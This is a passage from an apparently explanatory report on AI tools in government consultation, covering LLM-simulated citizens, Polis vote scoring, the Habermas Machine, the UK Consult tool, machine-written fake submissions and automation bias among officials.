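However, the agents hardly needed to hear from each other to change their positions. In a control test, each agent saw only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, these groups ended up with almost the same division of opinion, on average, as the groups that had debated. A one-line reminder in the first round of an agent's starting position sharply reduced the number of changes. Le and colleagues found something similar in simulated negotiations. A partner's persuasive pitch raised the share of agents taking a proposed action from 6 to 36 percent, but listing the action as an option, without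 a pitch, raised it to 41 percent.

The final test used a real deliberative poll, in which a panel of citizens answers survey questions before and after studying and discussing an issue. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built 498 agents from the records of real people who answered the first survey, selecting people who matched the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent received a person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, then read short summaries of both sides and debated in a group of six. The percentages below exclude undecided people.

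| Share in favour of resuming construction | At the start | After reading the material | After discussion | After talking to itself instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |
| Range of all six models | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% | 27.9–48.6% |

The real panel's opinion barely changed during three days of deliberation, and the panel recommended resuming construction. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting it, even though the models gave the real outcome when the researchers asked them directly. Giving the reactors a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel.

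Agents also discounted other participants' arguments. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when an argument came from another participant than when it had no stated source. When the researchers presented it as the agent's own previous statement, 81 to 93 percent switched. Real discussion depends on people giving weight to others' arguments, so this is a serious defect in a simulation of it.

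The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, since the real panel had study materials, expert presentations and moderators. But five of the six models were already significantly wrong at the start, before these could have had any effect. A government would also rarely know more than five facts about each person it wanted to simulate.

Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments for people to examine. An official preparing a consultation might find an objection the ministry had missed. But the surveys record opinions rather than reasons, so they cannot show whether the agents raised the same arguments real Koreans would have.

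### An evacuation plan with 13,000 agents

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a university project that used simulated people in a similar way, to find out what a plan had left out. The researchers worked with the university's emergency team for about 16 months, until August 2025. They first simulated 100 agents spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The staff saw little use in this because they had no way to compare the simulated rumours with real ones. The researchers then switched to simulating a stadium evacuation during the annual graduation ceremony, a real event they could watch.

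The first version of the stadium simulation had 500 agents, all students moving at the same speed. One staff member asked about people with disabilities. Another pointed out that every student might have at least two relatives in the audience, and that families would try to find each other. A third version had 3,000 agents, coordinators and a more realistic stadium. After the researchers watched the real ceremony in May 2025 and saw the worst crowding near the family seats, they added relatives and expanded the simulation to about 13,000 agents. A language model, GPT-4.1, generated each agent's destination and messages to its group, while ordinary rules moved the agents through the stadium.

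The staff used recordings of the 3,000-agent version to train volunteers before the 2025 ceremony. In August they used the full version to compare possible changes. Moving the coordinators, one of the staff's first ideas, made little difference. In simulated severe weather, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time needed to evacuate 80 percent of the agents by 23 percent. The team adopted new guidance for coordinators and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency, and sent the exit proposal to a feasibility review.

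Li and colleagues value the simulation mainly because staff, in correcting the specific mistakes of an obviously incomplete model, shared knowledge they had not thought to mention. The staff knew that families look for each other after a ceremony, but this had not come up when the researchers first asked what the simulation needed.

The simulation has much weaker support as a forecast. It reproduced the 20 minutes that people usually take to leave the stadium, which gave the staff some confidence in it, but an ordinary exit is poor evidence of how a crowd would behave during a bomb threat. Nobody has tested whether the new procedures make an evacuation safer. The researchers left a comparison with conventional agent-based models for later work. The benefit of the extra exit may come mostly from the shape of the stadium, which a conventional model could represent without a language model.

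Li and colleagues suggest using such simulations where staff can observe a recurring situation and have the authority to change procedures, as when a hospital plans beds for predictable busy periods. Online misinformation is a poor candidate because it usually has no stable baseline for comparison.

### Documented uses and vendors' offers

The emergency team, the best-documented user of these simulations, belongs to a university rather than a government. Li and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, policymakers had not put such systems into practice. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reported that governments were increasingly using AI to anticipate public reactions, but it did not name any of them.

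Vendors offer far more simulation tools than governments have documented using. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) lists Aaru, Simile and Expected Parrot among the firms that simulate human responses to surveys, prices, messages and hypothetical scenarios. Luo, Arora and Guirado observe in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) that many commercial products suit short-term marketing questions and do little to show how uncertain their answers are.

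Ni and colleagues published a website where policymakers can simulate how people in Germany, Hong Kong or mainland China would react emotionally to a procedure. The website uses GPT-4o, which matched real emotions poorly for mainland China in their test. They concluded that such agents are not yet ready for policymaking in culturally sensitive areas, and that should apply to the website too.

### Participation and accountability

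Luo and colleagues want to set conditions now, while adoption is still at an early stage. They argue that even an accurate simulation can be unsafe to use. A good model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design housing support or find the most effective way to deport people. An evacuation model that helps a university protect a crowd could also show an attacker where to do the most harm.

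They also worry that a simulation can make past discrimination look like a neutral finding. Suppose an agency has long turned away eligible disabled applicants, and others have stopped applying. A model calibrated on the agency's records would predict low demand for a new benefit, and the agency might then budget for too few claims. More records of the same kind would not correct the mistake, but disabled people could probably point it out at once.

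Luo and colleagues argue that governments should not simulate a population without its participation. The people affected should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model. They should then compare its results with their own experience and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation. Governments should also record who commissioned the simulation, who validated it and what it cannot capture. The body that commissioned it should not control the validation.

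The Korean results show why such a record would be useful. At the start of the reactor simulation, support for construction ranged from 29 to 89 percent depending on the language model. An official who favoured the builder, or took its money, could try several models and publish the result showing the most support. Requiring officials to choose the model in advance and disclose every run would make this harder.

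The main objection to strict conditions is that the alternative is often no consultation at all. More than 11,000 people took part in Canada's consultation on its AI strategy, but they were self-selected, and Das and colleagues note that governments usually hold such consultations before specifying their programmes. Adults with few digital skills are among the least likely to be heard. A quick simulation might at least remind officials that these people exist, and demanding full participation could prevent even that. Involving thousands of graduation guests in designing an evacuation model would also be excessive, though asking a few wheelchair users would have been easy.

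This objection is persuasive when officials use a simulation to look for problems, but much less persuasive when they use it to estimate opinion. A random sample of 400 people would measure a simple percentage to within about 5 points, 19 times out of 20, if everyone answered. Real surveys do worse because many people refuse, but the simulated Koreans were wrong by 23 to 31 points on average. eWEEK also warns that officials with small budgets might treat a simulation as a reason to skip the survey. Even an accurate simulation would not involve asking real people for their views, which Pew Research Center considers central to polling. An office could use simulated citizens to find gaps in a draft questionnaire, and then send the questionnaire to real citizens.

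## Tools that gather and combine citizens' views

Asking real people avoids the main weakness of simulated citizens, but a ministry that receives 50,000 answers still has to make sense of them. Software can now do much of this work. Some programs map where voters agree, some draft a statement that a divided group might accept, and others sort written comments into themes. Each program's design determines how much each person's view counts, and officials who see only the finished chart or summary may not notice how.

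### How Polis turns votes into a map

Polis, a program from 2012, asks people to vote on short statements. A city planning its night buses might start with ten statements such as "Buses should run all night at weekends". Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to each other, which limits trolling, but they can add their own statements for others to vote on. The developers made the code public in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government, according to Participedia's *Polis* (2023).

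Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the program processes the votes. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Much of the table is usually empty because few people vote on everything. The program drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements and fills each remaining gap with the average vote on that statement.

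The program then places every participant on a flat map using principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing many measurements into a few. People who voted alike end up close together. Someone who voted on only 10 of 40 statements would land near the centre because most of their row consists of averages. To correct for this, the program multiplies their distance from the centre by √(40/10), or 2. Finally, it divides the participants into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates the groups most clearly.

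*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) objects that principal component analysis is designed for data other than yes-or-no votes. It also points out that people can be placed in a group whose typical member is far from them on the map. The grouping always produces at least two groups, even if a city broadly agrees, and it can't show all six camps in a city that has six.

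### A score that protects small groups

Polis ranks statements by a score that rewards agreement in every group. For each group, the program estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

(agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. Suppose the night-bus conversation has one group of 800 people and another of 200, and everyone votes on two statements.

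| | Agreement in the group of 800 | Agreement in the group of 200 | Agreement overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 721/802 × 41/202 = 0.18 |
| Statement B | 65% | 60% | 64% | 521/802 × 121/202 = 0.39 |

Statement A wins an ordinary vote by 12 percentage points, but B gets more than twice A's score. The formula gives both groups equal weight, so each member of the smaller group has much more influence than a member of the larger one. *Group Informed Consensus*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, says the formula is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority". It adds that even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low.

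This is a value judgment, and its merit depends on who is in the small group. If the 200 are night-shift workers whom the majority has forgotten, the score draws attention to them. If they are contractors who profit from closed tenders that statement A would open to competition, the score hides a reform that three quarters of voters want.

The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of early votes from producing extreme scores, but they also give a statement with no votes an estimate of one half in each group. Its score is then 0.25, which puts it above statement A. Scores also shrink as the number of groups grows. A statement with 80 percent agreement in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so an official cannot compare scores from different conversations.

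The formula multiplies the levels of agreement in each group, which doesn't always favour even support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one group of 70 percent of voters and another of 30 percent. A statement accepted by 60 percent of each group scores 0.36. A statement accepted by everyone in the smaller group but only 43 percent of the larger group scores 0.43, although overall support is still 60 percent. The second statement is hard to call common ground, because most of the larger group does not accept it. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest level of agreement in any group, so it would score the evenly supported statement higher.

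Blair and colleagues also tried the Polis method on a survey from the 2007 French presidential election that let voters approve of several candidates. The centrist François Bayrou had the most approval, at 47 percent, with support from across the political spectrum. But the Polis score ranked him 11th out of 12 because of where the program happened to draw the line between groups.

Missing votes make the problem worse. Participants in a typical Polis conversation cast only about 15 percent of the possible votes. When the researchers deleted votes from the French data to imitate the way Polis chooses which statements to show, the rankings at low participation tended to run opposite to the true ones. The failure may be less severe in practice, because a French election has far fewer candidates than a Polis conversation has statements, and because the researchers grouped voters only once, while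 Polis does so continuously. They propose a more stable score that splits voters into those who accept a statement and those who don't, repeats this for every statement, and averages the results.

### What the organiser decides

The organiser of a Polis conversation has at least as much influence as the formula. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) collected data from 271 conversations and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and usable records. Organisers write the first statements, decide whether to approve new ones before others can see them, and choose whom to invite. Participants had access to less than half of the statements a conversation eventually produced. They voted on more statements when the number remaining looked manageable.

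Gelauff found that nobody can reproduce the opinion groups Polis publishes from the exported votes. The program starts from its previous result each time new votes arrive, so the groups depend partly on the order of events. Yet reports and newspapers usually lead with the number of groups, as if Polis had discovered it in the population. Gelauff recommends that organisers clean the data and run their own analysis after voting closes. As with simulated citizens, an official could abuse this freedom by publishing only the most convenient analysis. An official who favours a contractor could also reject statements about the contract's price. If organisers release the anonymous votes, which Polis allows, outsiders can at least check the totals.

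Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat that showed a nationally representative sample several summaries of the same kind of material. People felt better represented by a summary from a method based on voting theory than by the one from Polis.

### Drafting a statement for a divided group

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes new statements, whereas Polis can only rank statements that people have already written. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach understanding through discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question.

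Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts perhaps 32 versions of a joint statement. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings using ranked-choice voting and shows the group one or more of the winners. The members rank those statements themselves and criticise the one that comes first. The system revises it in response, and the members vote again.

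The vote count involves a different value judgment from the one in Polis. Suppose three members of a group of five want a lower voting age and two oppose it. Draft X backs the change, draft Y proposes a trial in local elections, and draft Z rejects the change. If the three supporters rank them X, Y, Z and the two opponents rank them Z, Y, X, then X wins, beating each rival by three votes to two. Everyone could have accepted Y, but a count of rankings doesn't measure how strongly people object. The system finds common ground only if enough people in the majority prefer a conciliatory draft, or if every draft is conciliatory. A different counting rule could give more weight to the minority, and Tessler and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage because a government could state openly which rule it had chosen.

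The main evidence comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), which reports experiments with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred statements written by the AI to those written by human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, whereas only reading each other's opinions did not bring people closer. The AI's developers repeated the exercise with a demographically representative sample of the British population and again found that groups converged on some topics.

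*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a modest preference for the machine, at just over 56 percent, where 50 would mean no difference. The machine's larger advantage was speed, as it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. Tests of the system's separate parts suggest that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed, more than the drafting did.

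The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after criticism gave minority views more than their share. This shift might be desirable, since the majority has already had its say, but nobody had chosen it. A city using the system would want to know about it before calling the outcome a joint statement.

### Critics and successors

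*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises several objections to the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so a system that searches for the most acceptable wording is based on a misunderstanding of his work. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the counting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that such systems can take the politics out of political questions and weaken the organisations that stand between citizens and the state.

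Volpe's objection is the most serious for public decisions. In the experiments, members wrote to the machine rather than to each other, so nobody had to answer an opponent's argument directly. A statement can win broad approval by leaving out the point people disagree on. If that point is who pays for the night buses, the city is no closer to a decision. However, the participants did change their views, and many consultations don't expose people to opposing arguments at all.

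*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study asked people about the prospect of taking part and did not have them judge real output, so it does not contradict the higher ratings for the machine's statements. But if sceptics stay away, the remaining group will find agreement more easily and represent the public less well.

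Later work has extended the idea more than it has retested it. Theoretical work by Fish and colleagues (2025) offers guarantees that a set of statements will represent participants' opinions proportionally. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that the Habermas Machine saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This would remove the limit set by participants' attention, but it brings back the problem of simulated debates, in which agents' opinions shifted in ways that real people's did not. It would be more useful to a government for an independent team to repeat the original experiments with a real decision at stake than for researchers to develop another extension.

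### Sorting 50,000 responses

Governments use a simpler kind of tool to handle written consultations. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials or consultants read a sample, list the themes, and then go through every response to mark which themes it mentions. Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI, automates most of this. It drafts a list of themes from all the responses, policy staff edit the list, and a language model assigns themes to each response.

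The best-known use of Consult was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales in 2025. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. In another evaluation of Consult, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response. At that pace, the experts could check about 4,200 responses in 22 hours, so they probably looked at less than a tenth of the total.

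Other tools show similar savings on sorting responses. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that PlanAI, a tool for local planning departments, cut the analysis of responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes in its first trial. The saving on a whole consultation is smaller, because people still have to review themes and write the report. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 percent of the total cost and time for a medium-sized consultation.

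### How accurate the sorting is

Evaluators compare the tool's themes with those of a human reviewer using the F1 score. Suppose a reviewer assigns themes A, B and C to a response and the tool assigns A and B. Everything the tool assigned was right, so its precision is 1, but it found only two of the three themes, so its recall is 2/3. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.8

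A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. People do not reach it either, because they often disagree about what a response means.

| Consultation | Tool and reviewer (F1) | Two reviewers (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier test) |
| Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability and health benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport tool, reviewers working independently | 0.75 | – |
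| Transport tool, reviewers correcting its answers | 0.93 | – |

On these figures, Consult is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. The government also announced that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts on the water responses 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. That comparison favours the tool, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. Suppose a third group of people agreed with each of the others 55 percent of the time, and all three agreed in 35 percent of cases. The third group would match at least one of the others in 55 + 55 − 35 = 75 percent of cases without being any better than they are.

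The two transport results also suggest that showing reviewers the tool's answers first can raise the score. The score was 0.75 when reviewers worked independently and 0.93 when they started from the tool's answers and changed what they disagreed with. The two tests used different consultations, but part of the gap probably comes from reviewers leaving doubtful answers alone. Reviewers in the Scottish and benefits evaluations of Consult also saw the tool's answers first, so those scores may be too high.

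Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) includes a separate test on responses from an online campaign. When two people reviewed each response, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored only 0.48 against each other. In a second round with one reviewer, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator considers this encouraging, but such a large jump suggests that the score depends heavily on the review method.

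The same evaluation did find that the tool worked about equally well for disabled and non-disabled respondents, with scores of 0.819 and 0.815. The test covered almost 71,000 answers, so it would probably have detected any large difference.

### What a list of themes leaves out

Errors in the list of themes matter more than errors in sorting, because a response cannot count towards a theme that isn't on the list. In the Scottish consultation, reviewers marked 14 percent of responses as containing something that no theme covered. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) found in *Consult Evaluation* that the tool used this label only 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Most of the missing themes had been on the tool's first, longer list and had disappeared when it was shortened. In the later benefits consultation, where staff chose themes from the long list, the share of responses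 marked this way was 4.5 percent.

Makinson and colleagues argue that small errors rarely matter to policy because the ranking of themes hardly changes. But in the question they chose as an illustration, the reviewers' corrections changed which theme came first, and so what a minister would have been told was the public's main concern. Consult put theme A first, with 318 mentions, and theme B second, with 277. After the corrections, B had 329 mentions and A had 250.

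Counting themes also does little to show how good an argument is. Suppose 5,000 people tell the water review that they are angry about sewage, and one engineer points out that a proposed rule would make a treatment plant illegal. The engineer's letter might be the most important response, but it would appear in the summary as one mention of "regulation", if at all. The transport department's tool searches separately for such rare points, called "golden insights". The tool's evaluation also recommends that staff read a random sample of responses to catch what the tool has missed.

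Sampling works well for common themes but not for rare ones. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a theme that appears in 2 percent of responses, an official needs to read about 150 responses. If the theme appears in 0.1 percent, the official needs to read about 3,000. The Water Commission sensibly had its policy experts individually read the long submissions from companies, regulators and campaign groups, but it did not do the same for submissions from experts who responded as private citizens through the online form.

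### What governments did with the results

Advocates most often cite a case from Taiwan. In 2015, vTaiwan, a project of volunteer programmers and officials, used Polis to ask how the government should regulate Uber. In 2016, the government announced taxi rules that followed several points participants had agreed on. For example, app-based taxis no longer had to be yellow, and the apps had to show passengers who the driver was. Small and colleagues describe vTaiwan as their most consequential work with a government and list later conversations on Airbnb, online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent.

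This is the most convincing example of influence because the rules match the agreed points, but that match doesn't show what the government would have done otherwise. Taxi companies were also pressing for regulation, and officials met them and Uber before settling the details. The dispute continued despite the rules. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after the government raised its fines, and returned a few months later by working with licensed car-rental firms.

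Britain's water review is weaker evidence. The government says Consult helped to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Speed is a benefit, but the government does not claim that people's responses changed what ministers decided. Nationalisation was the most common theme in the 361 answers explaining why people had chosen "other" in a question about priorities, appearing in 19 percent of them. The government had excluded nationalisation from the review in advance, so even a perfect summary of these answers could not have led to it. River Action and Surfers Against Sewage, two campaign groups that had responded to the review, complained in their *Water Commission Interim Report Analysis* (2025) that the interim report did not propose the systemic reform they wanted.

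In the disability case, the timing rules out Consult as the reason ministers dropped the tighter criteria. They dropped them on 1 July 2025, the day after the consultation closed, under pressure from their own members of parliament. The Incubator's evaluation, meant to help the department decide whether to use Consult on the full set of responses, dates from late August.

American uses are more recent. Gelauff lists a version of Polis that a Hawaiian state office used in 2025 for work on economic recovery. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, almost 8,000 people cast more than a million votes in a Polis conversation in early 2025 about what the area should be like in 25 years, and a language model summarised the results for local planners. California opened a state programme for online deliberation the same year, starting with recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires. A 25-year plan is a poor test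 of whether the public's votes influence officials, because so much can change before anyone can check. Recording officials' intentions before they see the votes, and comparing them with what they do afterwards, would be more informative.

A clearer case of a changed decision involved no AI mediation. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and the public objected to the American rules for allocating donated kidneys because they gave weight to the years of life a patient would gain, which seemed unfair to older people. After many rounds of consultation, the authorities adopted a formula with ten factors. The process took 20 years, which is a good argument for faster tools. But it also let the people affected repeatedly see a draft, object and see what changed, which a single summary of responses does not allow.

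### Who takes part

The 50,114 responses to the water review came mostly from campaigns. The Independent Water Commission (2025) breaks them down by route.

| Route | Responses |
|---|---|
| Joint campaign by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage | 28,458 |
| Organise campaign | 15,741 |
| Surfers Against Sewage "Ocean Activist" survey | 3,176 |
| WildFish campaign | 970 |
| Official online form | 1,605 |
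| Email and post | 164 |

More than 96 percent of respondents therefore came through an organisation with a position on the issue. Campaigns are a legitimate part of politics, and many of these people would not have found a 73-question official form on their own. But a count of themes in their answers reflects who mobilised as well as what the public thinks. The Commission openly noted where campaigns had inflated the number of answers to a question, and it reported two of the campaigns separately.

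Polis conversations vary even more in size. The largest in Gelauff's data had 33,547 participants and was run by Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement founded in 2018. Austria's national climate assembly drew more than 5,000 people into five conversations. Gelauff excluded 94 of the 271 conversations because they had fewer than 100 voters. Organisers can avoid self-selection by recruiting a representative sample, as the AI company Anthropic did when it asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a language model. Few public consultations do this, because an open invitation is cheaper and avoids complaints about exclusion.

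Counting methods cannot correct for people who never took part. Polis protects a small group from a large one only if members of the small group vote, and the benefits evaluation checked for bias only among respondents, comparing disabled people with non-disabled people. On a question such as night buses, the people with the most at stake may be at work when the invitation arrives.

### Submissions that a machine wrote

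Language models make it easy to send a government thousands of different letters. Officials can spot a template campaign at once. The 970 WildFish responses, for example, followed a single text, and the Commission treated them as one campaign. If a language model had reworded each letter, they might have seemed to come from 970 people who had reached the same conclusion independently.

Fake submissions are older than these models. The New York attorney general found in 2021 that almost 18 million of the 22 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission on its 2017 internet rules were fake. Many used the names of real people without their knowledge. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write about 1,000 comments on a health-insurance proposal in Idaho. His comments made up more than half of those the government received, and people who tried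 to distinguish them from human-written comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the authorities and asked them to disregard his comments.

Current models write far better than earlier ones. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that people in Britain can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that such tools could quickly undermine public consent, and suggested limiting each citizen to one submission. The article also warns that foreign states could flood a consultation. These warnings do not show how often consultations are flooded.

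Using a chatbot to write a letter is not fraud, and it may allow someone who struggles with written English to make a good objection for the first time. The harm comes when one person pretends to be many, which checking the writing style would not reveal. Checking identity would, but strict checks can also exclude honest people, as they did in India's food programme. An official could instead ask a random sample of respondents whether they had sent the letters, which would at least show how large the problem was.

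The damage fake submissions do depends partly on the method. A summary that ranks themes by frequency favors whoever sends the most letters. Polis can be vulnerable even when real people outnumber the fake accounts. Suppose the 200 people in the smaller group of the night-bus example were fake accounts that all voted alike, and the other 800 were real. The program would probably place the fake accounts in a group of their own, and the product formula would then let them veto any statement. Gelauff excluded two conversations because of doubts about the votes.

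Publishing the responses would let outsiders look for such patterns. When a member of parliament asked about the water submissions, the minister replied that publication was a matter for the Commission, not the government (Hardy 2025, *Independent Water Commission*).

### Participation and corruption

The evaluations of Polis, the Habermas Machine and Consult measured agreement, preferences and accuracy, not corruption. The evidence that citizen participation can reduce corruption comes from older programmes that did not use AI.

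Participatory budgeting, which lets residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget, began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. In a 2014 study, Sónia Gonçalves found that Brazilian municipalities that adopted it spent a larger share of their budgets on health and sanitation, and that infant mortality fell. Different spending priorities could explain these results equally well as less theft. In a small 2007 comparison, Yves Zamboni measured corruption more directly, using findings from Brazil's audit lottery, which selected municipalities at random. He found fewer irregularities in municipalities with participatory budgeting than in similar ones without it. But municipalities decided for themselves whether to adopt participatory budgeting, and honest mayors may be more willing to share power over the budget.

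In community monitoring, residents check a service rather than plan it. In Uganda, Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson randomly chose 25 of 50 rural communities for meetings at which residents compared their clinic's performance with that of other clinics and agreed a plan with the staff. After a year, deaths of children under five were a third lower than in the other communities. A much larger trial by Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later tested a similar programme there and found no effect on child deaths, although treatment improved somewhat. The larger trial is the better guide to what a government should expect. Neither result measures bribery, since a clinic can improve for other reasons, such as nurses turning up on time.

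In the Indonesian road experiment, which did measure theft, the meetings reduced missing wages but not missing materials. In the early 1990s, Ugandan schools received on average only 13 percent of a government grant meant for them, and local officials kept most of the rest. The government then began publishing each transfer in newspapers so that parents and head teachers knew how much should arrive. By 2001, schools were receiving more than 80 percent. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found larger gains at schools closer to a newspaper outlet, which suggests that the information helped, but other school finance reforms took place in the same years.

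In the Ugandan schools, parents learned a specific amount and could compare it with what their school had received. A Polis conversation about education would have shown the government that parents wanted better-funded schools, which it already knew, but would not have shown parents where the money had gone. Language models could help parents trace the money by turning a ministry's payment records into a plain notice for each school. A head teacher who found a shortfall would still need a place to report it and an official there who was not involved in the theft.

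## Do officials defer to model outputs?

Most of the tools described so far leave the final decision to a person. An auditor reads ALICE's alerts, policy staff edit Consult's themes, and a minister can ignore a forecast. Governments count on these people to correct a tool's mistakes, which they can do only if they notice the mistakes and are willing to overrule the tool.

### Good and bad reasons to follow a score

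A benefits officer who refuses a claim because a program rates it as probably fraudulent, even though the claimant's documents are in order, may be showing automation bias. This means following an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. Much of the early research on it came from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Their instruments contradicted the advice, but 75 percent of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake.

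Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at contrary evidence from people who look at it and still trust the machine. More time might help an officer who hadn't opened the documents, but it would do little for one who had read them and still believed the program. Automation bias also includes missing a problem because the system gave no warning. This may be the more harmful mistake in anti-corruption work, because selective labels can cause a program to miss whole kinds of corruption.

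The same refusal could have other explanations. In selective adherence, the officer follows the program mainly when its output matches an existing belief, such as that foreign claimants cheat. In anchoring, the officer's judgment shifts towards a number regardless of who or what produced it. Similarly, Claude confirmed more of the Ukrainian price alerts when it could see an earlier system's verdict.

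The officer may also be right to defer to the program. Suppose the officer judges 80 percent of claims correctly and the program 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 claims they will disagree on about 260, and the program will be right on about 180 of those. An officer who always deferred would make about 80 mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, but would avoid about 180 others. A researcher who counted only the 80 would mistake deference for a bias, even though it reduced the total number of mistakes.

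An experiment can separate these explanations by giving everyone the same advice, along with evidence against it. A random half are told that the advice comes from a machine, and the rest that it comes from an equally accurate human. If people follow the machine more often, they are deferring to automation as such. Changing the claimant's apparent background tests for selective adherence. Adding a group that sees no advice shows how much the number itself shifts people's judgments. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used part of this design with 372 Danish doctors, who assessed urinary infections before and after seeing a test result. The result appeared either as an AI prediction or as an ordinary dipstick test of the same accuracy.

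### School boards in the Netherlands

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in which participants acted as members of a Dutch school board that had to let one of three teachers go after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that the score came from a machine-learning algorithm, and others that it came from consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

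In the second and third studies, the teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table shows how often participants followed the score and dismissed that teacher.

| Share who followed the score | Study 1: 605 citizens | Study 2: 904 citizens | Study 3: 1,345 civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
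| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch surname | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan surname | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The comparison of surnames covers only participants of Dutch descent, 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants.

The studies found no automation bias. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, and civil servants followed it less often. The studies could have missed a small bias, because even the two groups of citizens combined were large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more.

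Participants were also surprisingly dismissive of both sources. About nine in ten overruled the score, even though they had read that it was 95 percent accurate. If they believed that figure, many probably gave the score too little weight. The experiments test whether the word "algorithm" gives a score more authority, not whether people use the score well.

The evidence for selective adherence among citizens is fairly weak. The difference of 3.7 points between the surnames is statistically significant only if we assume in advance, as the researchers did, that any bias would go against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. The surname made a difference of 1 point when the score came from an algorithm, compared with almost 7 points when it came from the consultants. This contrast could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show whether an algorithm weakens this kind of discrimination, though it makes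 a marked increase look unlikely.

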